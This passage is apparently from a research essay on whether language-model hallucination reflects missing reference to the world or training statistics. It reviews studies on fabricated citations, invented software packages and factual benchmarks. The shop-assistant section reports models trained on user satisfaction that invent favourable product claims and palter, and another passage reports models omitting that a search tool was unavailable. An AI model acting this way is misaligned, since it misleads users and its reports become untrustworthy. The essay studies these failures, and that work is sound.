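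We should be careful about what such interventions show. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal, every reply began like a refusal, but only about a third ended up as refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without intervening on its internal state, worked equally well. The push may therefore have changed only how the replies began.

### Familiarity or truth?

A deflationist can reply that these features track only how familiar a name is, which is a fact about form. To test this reply, we need errors that involve familiar names and strong associations.

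Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a fact from the database Wikidata. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on what the model associates with the name.

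A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the answer depends little on her name, so they call it unassociated. They tested how well several detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC scores for LLaMA.

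| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the sentence to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the end of the sentence | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors. On associated errors, page views and probability did no better than chance, and the probes did only somewhat better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true.

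The same difference affected training. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on questions with associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

The score of 0.69 is the best evidence in this experiment for something beyond familiarity, because answer probability and page views carried no information about the same errors. It's weak evidence, though, because some kinds of question may produce more associated errors than others, and Kazei's comparisons show that a probe can exploit such differences.

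These results show that a model's state differs when it recalls Michael Jordan's sport and when it guesses Michael Batkin's, and that the difference affects whether it answers. They refute the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes recall from invention. They also weaken Hicks, Humphries and Slater's objection that "confabulation" wrongly suggests that a model remembers when it is right and fills gaps when it is wrong. That description fits the Jordan and Batkin cases quite well, though not the case of Obama and Chicago, where the model produces the false answer in much the same way as a true one.

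Deflationists can still defend the more modest claim that a model has no general and reliable signal for the truth of its own answers. The truth directions in newer models are the best evidence against this claim. But researchers found these directions mostly by giving models simple statements to read, and the directions could still reflect what most texts agree on. They also don't provide the separate representation of each proposition that Mácha asks for.

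The familiarity signal doesn't show that a model's words refer. People can recognize a name without knowing whose it is, and in Kripke's account they can refer to someone they have heard of only once. The signal also doesn't reliably indicate whether a name has a bearer. Without any intervention, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 81% of Brzezinka's questions about obscure real athletes but only 64% of those about invented ones.

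A model's ability to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones isn't evidence against reference either, since people can do the same. But it is a problem for the missing-reference argument. The best version of that argument is that nothing checks a model's output because the model can't compare it with the world. Ferrando and colleagues found that pretraining on text had produced a partial check. If that check can stop a model from inventing facts about Wilson Brown without giving its words any new link to the world, then a lack of reference can't be enough to make it invent them.

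## Do errors follow the frequency of text or the state of the world?

If only patterns in text guide a model's output, the model should be most accurate about the subjects people write about most. It should make errors where common wording suggests something false, and it should describe things that don't exist as readily as real ones.

### Common facts and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents,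 so greater difficulty doesn't explain the model's lower accuracy on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for some questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many, so the documents had probably caused the right answers.

When the subject and the answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them didn't predict the model's accuracy. This suggests that accuracy depended on text that could support the answer, not just text about the subject.

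Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, a model with 6 billion parameters was right about 15% of the time, and the much larger GPT-3 was right only 19% of the time.

Newer models have learned far more of these rare facts, but they can't always produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to that fact and having it continue, and whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. But without first writing out any reasoning, it could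 recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

Both the missing-reference argument and the statistical account lead us to expect more errors about rare facts, but neither fully explains this result. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about facts seen once concerns facts missing from the training text, whereas Gemini had learned these facts and failed to retrieve them. This failure would have to count as a case of what they call "poor models". A missing link to the world doesn't explain the failure either, because reasoning recovered many of the facts without adding such a link.

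Some errors also become more common as subjects become more popular. Cheang and colleagues sorted LLaMA's and Mistral's answers by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors that owed little to the subject's name, and only 1% were errors built on a learned association, like placing Obama's birth in Chicago. For the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. Popularity also affects some models more than others. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the precision of DeepSeek V3.2's output rose from 37% to 48% as subjects became better documented, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 43% and 46%.

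### Larger or just better known?

A better test uses questions where frequency and truth point to different answers. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, but Brazil is much larger. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models at many points during pretraining which of two countries was larger, which of two people was born first, and similar questions. They then worked out whether each item's frequency in the training text so far, its position in the question, or its true value best predicted the models' choices.

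They found that models went through three stages, first favouring the item they had encountered more often, then the item in a certain position in the question, and finally the correct one. Not every model reached the last stage. On questions about the area of countries, the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position. The 13-billion model began to follow the true areas after roughly 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model after roughly 400 billion.

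The first stage is close to what a crude version of the parrot account predicts. At the earliest available point in the 32-billion-parameter model's training, frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds that asked for the smaller item, where the better-known item is usually the wrong answer.

The last stage is harder to explain on that version, because the model learned from text alone and still came to follow the countries' areas where relying on the number of mentions would have led to errors. A deflationist can reply that the text also contains the areas, so the model is still following text. That is true, but a deflationist who says so concedes the statistical account's claim that text can carry information about the world and that a model can extract it.

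Chan and colleagues also tested whether frequency causes the first stage. They trained small models on a mixture of ordinary text and sentences that stated correct comparisons. When they selected the text so that every country appeared about equally often, the preference for frequent names weakened and the correct method emerged sooner. With ordinary text, some of the preference lasted to the end of training. These models had only 163 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't prove that frequency is also the cause in large models.

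A model asked which of two items is larger can often answer correctly by choosing the more popular one, even if it doesn't know their sizes. In most of the datasets in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the more popular item is also the larger one well over half the time. For atoms the figure is only 24%, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon are light. A test that left out such exceptions would overestimate how much a model knew.

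### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make mistakes about facts they can state correctly. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the possible answers. A model may choose Einstein despite the "not" because he is so strongly associated with relativity.

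With its reasoning limited, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of these errors, it answered correctly when asked separately about the relevant facts for each scientist. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a theorem. Suppose a question activates two associations, one leading to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly the frequency of the misleading association in the training text divided by that of the correct one. If the misleading association is nine times as common, the model should give the wrong answer at least about nine times out of ten. But they assume that once the question has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. This comes close to assuming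 the conclusion, since a model that used the clue about relativity would shift its weight towards Fermi. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the associations occur in any model's training text.

Fame alone doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in multiple-choice tests. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the well-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. The two papers use different models and questions, so fame may cause errors in one setting but not the other. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors in their test come from a more specific association, such as one between a person and an award.

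These errors resemble the case of the model that could date both Aristotle and Galileo but accepted that one had learned from the other. The simplest statistical account, in which a model guesses because its training text lacks the information, doesn't explain them, because the model has the evidence it needs. Missing reference doesn't explain them well either, because the model's words are no more connected to the world when it answers the separate questions correctly.

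A second set of questions gives deflationists better evidence. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances and walking go together in text, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Missing reference would lead us to expect well-formed but absurd errors like these. But people also fall for trick questions, and the deflationary account doesn't obviously explain why one model makes ten times as many of these mistakes as another.

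### What invented citations look like

Citations have a clear standard of truth, since the cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched three databases for the 69,557 citations they produced. Under a strict matching rule, the share without a match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

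These figures overstate how much the models invented. About 58% of the unmatched citations were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold, and a looser rule gives a range of 9.3% to 23.8%. Another 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% did not detectably resemble any paper in the databases. So most were closer to false details about real papers than to invented entities. On Kripke's picture of names, a garbled citation that derives from a real paper may still be about that paper.

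Wholly invented papers are more common in some collections. In the real-world sample of fake citations in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, 55% were plausible but entirely made up. Unlike Naser's data, this sample doesn't include real papers that a matching rule missed.

Fabricated citations usually have the right format, and often the journal or conference is real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes citations whose parts are plausible but which match no real paper. Some pair a well-known software engineering journal with a title it never published, and others combine surnames from the right field into a team that never wrote together.

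Models tend to be more accurate about citation details that many texts share, such as a journal's name, than about details that belong to a single paper. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references on computer science topics from each of several models, and authors were the least accurate field for every model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), summarizing earlier work on citations of real papers, instead identifies the DOI, a paper's permanent identification code, as the least accurate field and the title as the most accurate. It also cites a finding that models are more accurate about papers with more citations.

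Error rates also vary by subject. Under Naser's strict rule, 27% of citations in artificial intelligence and language processing had no match, compared with 50% in structural engineering, which has a smaller presence online. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent papers than for classic ones. The size of this difference is unclear, because the average rates given for the two requests, 74% and 55%, are both higher than the overall rate of 42%.

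Rates in published papers are much lower, partly because people choose most references themselves and check some of the rest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and database gaps had always kept some references from matching a known title, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science and law manuscripts. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they used this excess to estimate that there were 146,932 nonexistent citations in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

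Counting individual fakes gives a much smaller number. The Lancet audit that Leiter Reports quotes in *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. That estimate may include errors that no model made, and the Lancet audit may have missed many fakes, so both figures are uncertain, but both sources show an increase. In the Lancet data, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no nonexistent titles in the 2021 conference proceedings it checked, but 38 across four conferences in 2025.

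The published fakes also show how models fill in names. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in the excess citations were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. Those who did match had published 69% more papers than authors in comparable real citations. Sometimes a fake citation credits a real paper to real people who didn't write it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, includes an example with a real title and the right venue but four wrong authors.

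Both accounts predict this pattern of errors. A scholar bluffing from memory would probably also choose a real journal and a famous name, so the pattern isn't evidence that the words lack reference.

### Packages that nobody published

The most direct test of missing reference uses a name for something that doesn't exist, because such a name has nothing to refer to on any theory of how models' words work. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. Some asked for an impossible algorithm, and others named a downloadable software package that nobody had ever published.

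The models produced fabricated code or claims in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The remaining 15% were sound answers without a refusal, such as correcting a misspelled name. Of the fabrications, 66% (about 36% of all responses) were confident and came with no warning, while 19% came with a warning that the thing might not exist or be possible. Another 13% solved a different problem without saying so, and the rest were broken or empty. Another language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of outcomes but only 67% of the finer categories.

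One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package for npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. Sixteen of the 17 models fabricated an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

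Larger models did better, but the improvement was much greater on some kinds of request than on others. The table shows how often models of different sizes fabricated.

| Model size (parameters) | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

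The deflationary account predicts that models will treat empty names like real ones, and for npm and Rust packages they mostly did. The wording of the request also mattered. Models fabricated in 64% of responses when asked for internal documentation, but in 43% when the user said they were learning the language. Deflationists might expect this, because documentation seldom says that the package it describes doesn't exist, so a likely continuation describes the package. But each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests may account for some of the gap.

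But the absence of a referent can't explain why models fabricated much more often for some empty names than for others. They fabricated in 94% of responses about nonexistent npm packages, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java features. They did so in only 14% of responses to misspelled names of real packages, even though those names didn't belong to any package either.

The statistical account better explains the difference between the first two columns of the table. Textbooks discuss impossibility results, and the same reasoning applies to many requests, so a larger model can learn to recognize impossible ones. Whether anyone has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Few texts list packages that don't exist, and someone might have published a new one after the model's training ended. A programmer without access to the registry couldn't tell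 whether the package exists either, but could say that they had never heard of it.

The models therefore lacked a habit of abstaining. They refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that could be satisfied, so they were almost never overcautious. The fabrications that came with a warning are especially hard to attribute to missing reference, because the model had already output the relevant doubt and then wrote the code anyway. Warnings accompanied 29% of fabrications by the three models that fabricated least, but only 4% of those by the two oldest models.

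The experiment by Dasu and colleagues doesn't show whether models treat an invented name differently from a real but unfamiliar one, because its solvable requests replace a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job but may not be equally obscure. Brzezinka's test comes closer to this comparison. In that test, Gemma-4-12B declined most questions about obscure real athletes and most questions about invented ones, which counts against the deflationary prediction. Dasu and colleagues also didn't test any closed models, and they ran the smaller models in a compressed form that may have made them perform worse.

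### Similar training, different error rates

If missing reference determined how much models fabricate, models that learned in similar ways should fabricate at similar rates. Consistent with this, two of OpenAI's open-weight models that differ mainly in size, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, both fabricated in 46% of responses to Dasu and colleagues' requests. Differences between requests also accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. This suggests that many models share a weakness, but the statistical account also predicts shared weaknesses because the models learn from similar text.

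Other comparisons don't fit. Under Naser's looser matching rule, the share of unmatched citations fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5. Qwen2.5-Coder fabricated in 37% of its responses to the impossible programming requests and DeepSeek-R1-Distill in 68%, though both models have 32 billion parameters. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show what caused these differences, but it would be surprising if one model's words had much more reference than another's.

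When Hu and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason for longer, its error rate on the questions about scientists fell from 24% to 6%, though Gemini's rose slightly with more reasoning, from 2.5% to 3.1%. Claude's training was the same in both settings, so whatever link its words have to the world was the same too. A deflationist can answer that missing reference makes errors possible, while training and reasoning determine how many there are. But then the account no longer predicts how often a model will fabricate, or about what.

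## Does adding images, sources or feedback reduce fabrication?

If language models fabricate because they lack a link to the world, training them on more text shouldn't end fabrication, and images should reduce it more than documents or corrections do. Developers have now tried all of these.

### Fabrication rates since 2024

A test that counts only right answers treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores them differently in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. A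 model that gets many questions right can still have a high rate if it guesses at the rest.

When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon led with 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, later led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 44. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54 on a harder version of the test that omits questions that had become too easy. The table converts published scores for four models into approximate shares of all questions. GPT-5.5's scores come from an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking.

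| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | Harder |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | Harder |

Gemini 4 Carbon was tested on harder questions than Gemini 3 Pro. It was right only about five percentage points more often, but it was wrong about an eighth as often. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model but still gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions.

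A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate (1%) in the ranking that GPT-6 Astra led, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

Other measures have improved less. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that when five recent models wrote code, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate hasn't improved in two years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

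Reasoning models didn't fabricate less at first. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on real ChatGPT conversations with web access. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 12.9% of its factual claims wrong, and the reasoning model o3 got 12.7% wrong. At least one major error appeared in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 22.0% of o3's, though o3's slightly higher rate may only be because it made more claims per response. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got only 4.5% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses.

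*HalluScore* (2026), which tests models on Arabic questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucination, reports an error rate above 80% for o3, among the highest of the models it covers. Newer reasoning models have continued to improve on other tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had complained of an error. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning, so longer reasoning can't fully explain it.

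Bender's forecast that fabrication would persist has therefore been right so far. But the amount of text a model learns from doesn't seem to determine how much it fabricates. arrowtsx's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) quotes hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has about half as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. arrowtsx suggests that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer. That is possible, but these models differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show it. GPT-5.5's rate is about three times GLM-5.2's, and there is no reason to think that a difference in how well their words refer explains the gap.

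### Images

Bender has conceded that models trained on images and text may meet her definition of understanding in an "extremely thin way". A defender of the missing-reference argument should therefore expect these models to fabricate at least a little less than text-only models, especially about things that appear in pictures.

Models that accept pictures still describe objects that aren't in them, an error researchers call object hallucination. A model shown a plate and a knife may add a fork, because forks usually lie beside plates and knives. Training on pictures has linked the model's word "fork" to forks as well as pictures can, and the picture in its input shows no fork. The error comes from relying on what is usually there. People with confabulation make similar errors when they report a habit as something they did yesterday.

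Accepting images doesn't seem to stop models from inventing things in text either. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on terms and entities that don't exist. Gemma 3 had the highest hallucination rate, 73.3%, although all but its smallest versions accept images. The text-only models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 had the lowest rates, 7.3% and 9.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had an 88% hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test, also accepts images.

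These comparisons show that training on pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low fabrication rate. They can't rule out an effect, because the models also differ in training text, size and post-training.

A defender could reasonably reply that pictures link only some words to the world, and that nobody can photograph a nonexistent concept. But this also applies to legal decisions. A photograph of a courthouse doesn't show which cases the judges decided there, so a model trained on a million such photographs could still invent *Varghese*. To explain that invention by missing reference, the defender would have to describe a link to court decisions other than a record of them.

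Kalai and colleagues' statistical account allows the distribution a model learns to include other kinds of input as well as text. Their lower bound on errors therefore also applies to a calibrated base model trained on photographs.

### Sources

Bender doubts that documents can eliminate fabrication. Hicks, Humphries and Slater share this doubt because a model might send a database the wrong query, and because training a model on the database makes similar text more likely but doesn't ensure that the model reproduces the information.

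Despite both problems, sources can help greatly when they contain the answer. In the test where models had to choose between two scientists, adding text-only profiles of both to the prompt nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors. This was an unusually easy case because the experimenters had already found the right documents. A chatbot that searches the web also has to find the relevant page, decide whether to trust it and use it correctly.

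OpenAI's figures from ChatGPT suggest how much this second part matters. All four models could browse the web, but GPT-4o made a major error in about one response in five, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in about one in twenty. Access to sources alone wasn't enough to make GPT-4o reliable, though GPT-5 did much better with the same kind of access. The figures don't show how many errors browsing prevented, because they include no comparison without it.

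Models also differ in how often they report that they couldn't get a source. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable, then counted how often the final message failed to mention this. With reasoning set to its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Supplying documents doesn't guarantee that a model sticks to them, so its work still needs to be checked for invention. Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark for legal work now checks each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

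The success with the scientists' profiles is hard to reconcile with the prediction that documents won't help because they are only more linguistic form. A defender might answer that the profiles are linked to the world because people who knew about Fermi and Einstein wrote them. But people who knew about the world also wrote much of the pretraining text, so it is unclear why a profile of Fermi would supply the missing link in a prompt but not in the training text. The obvious difference is in access to evidence, since a model can consult the prompt directly but may have stored the training text badly.

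Bender argues in her slides that even a chatbot that was always correct would be a bad way to find information, because people would no longer refine their questions, compare sources or learn where each source stands. Better accuracy can't answer this objection, which is separate from the claim that chatbots' correct answers are correct by chance.

### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest way to make a model abstain is to tell it to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered a question they should have declined, while GPT-3.5-turbo did so 6% of the time. The two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. The test is small and measures only whether a model answers when it shouldn't, so it doesn't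 show that the other answers were all true. Still, the only intervention was a piece of text, which presumably doesn't connect a model's words to the things they stand for.

*PhantomBench* shows how incomplete this ability is. The models gave false information in 33.4% of responses when asked what a nonexistent concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. They could often deny that something existed, but didn't use that doubt when a user asked them to explain it as if it were real. Models similarly failed to use their doubt in the package requests where they warned that a package might not exist and then wrote code for it.

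Developers can also train a model to use its own uncertainty. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared training on a labelled dataset with training on signals of the model's own uncertainty, which require no labels. It tested six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment used 700 factual questions for development and 700 for testing, and no person or thing appeared in both sets, so a model couldn't do well on the test by memorizing facts during training.

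A model that declines more questions usually answers the easier ones, which makes its error rate look better. The paper therefore compares the two methods' errors after adjusting one method's threshold so that both answered about the same share of questions. It concludes that training on doubt signals was competitive with training on labels.

A label that marks an answer wrong carries information about the world, so a defender of the deflationary account could say that training on labels adds a link to the world. Doubt signals come from the model itself, so if they work about as well as labels, training on text had already given the model much of what it needed to abstain. The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names also suggested this.

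However, in *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined questions about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. In the study of invented packages, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of requests to write code. It had the lowest share of responses with an invented package, 2.15%, but 5.02% of the packages it mentioned were invented, the highest share of any model tested.

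Post-training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after pretraining, which used mainly text, than after reinforcement learning. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If a missing link to the world were the main problem, we would expect a model to lack such doubts.

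Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it may reduce hallucination at first but increase it later. Feedback can help or harm, depending on what it rewards. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that human ratings reduce errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Rewarding satisfied customers

*Machine Bullshit* tests what happens when a language model is rewarded for satisfying the user. In its main experiment, set in a simulated shop, a user who can see only prices asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The assistant has a table of the products' features. The experimenters created 1,200 scenarios in which the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, 1,200 in which it shows that the product lacks it, and 1,200 in which the entry is blank.

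They then compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified what each answer claimed about the feature. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had it.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
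| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, as intended. But when the assistant had no information about the feature, it invented a favourable answer about four times as often as before. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it contradicted that information about two thirds of the time. Hicks and his colleagues predicted that a bullshitting model would use its sources to sound convincing, and this result supports that prediction better than the evidence on web search does.

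The paper also measures indifference to truth with its Bullshit Index, defined as

BI = 1 − |r|.

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it and whether the model claims in its ordinary answer that the statement is true. The paper treats this probability as the model's belief. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on these probabilities, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it rated probable would also score near 0, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, keeps track of the truth.

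Training raised the index by 0.285. The association between the assistant's information and its claims also weakened, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that training made the model less inclined to report the truth without making it much worse at identifying it.

But the index can rise for reasons other than indifference. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If training makes it claim that the first three are true, the index rises to 0.35, but the model still claims the three statements it gives the highest probabilities and rejects the one it gives the lowest. So a higher index may mean that a model needs less evidence to make a claim, not that it has stopped using the evidence.

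The paper also counts forms of bullshit that needn't be false. Paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, rose by 57.8% in the shop, and claims without evidence rose by 55.6%. Before training, both had a similar effect on the quality of users' decisions, but afterwards paltering did the most harm. A test of factual accuracy would miss paltering because the statements are true. These counts are less certain than the figures for false claims, because human judges agreed only slightly about what belonged in each category.

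On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering made it produce 20.9% more empty rhetoric and 11.5% more paltering. Telling assistants that they also represented a company with its own interests increased every form of bullshit the study measured, including claims without evidence.

The shop experiment used a small model and rewarded it for customers' immediate satisfaction, so we can't infer that all training on human ratings has this effect. But it is good evidence about what caused the extra fabrication. Llama-3-8b learned from the same pretraining text in both conditions, and it is hard to see how customer ratings could have removed any reference its words had. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human ratings can even link a model's inner states to the facts, but they have in mind raters who prefer true answers. These ratings rewarded pleasing answers,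 and the model's output moved away from the facts in its own table.

### Do checked answers count as grounding?

Training on checked answers, unlike training on customers' ratings, rewards a model for matching a fact. Bender and Koller make exceptions for reading-comprehension data and unit tests, so they would find it hard to deny that this training also supplies some grounding.

Many current chatbots have had such training, so a defender who accepts this can no longer treat their fabrications as those of systems trained on form alone. The defender can instead claim that the more grounding a model has, the less it fabricates. This claim is more plausible, and the low error rates of recent reasoning models seem to support it.

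Checking a model's answers during training connects its output to facts, but also teaches it what to do when it lacks an answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, training can both strengthen that connection and encourage guessing. This may be why a model can have more factual knowledge than another and still guess more often, as Claude Fable 5.1 did compared with Gemini 4 Carbon. Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions should reduce guessing, even though the grader checks the same answers against the same facts.

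The instruction to abstain and the training on doubt signals are harder for the defender to account for, because neither checks an answer against anything outside the model. The defender could still count them as links to the world, because a model's doubts depend on text that people wrote about real things. But by that standard a base model trained only on text already has such a link, which contradicts the premise of the missing-reference argument.
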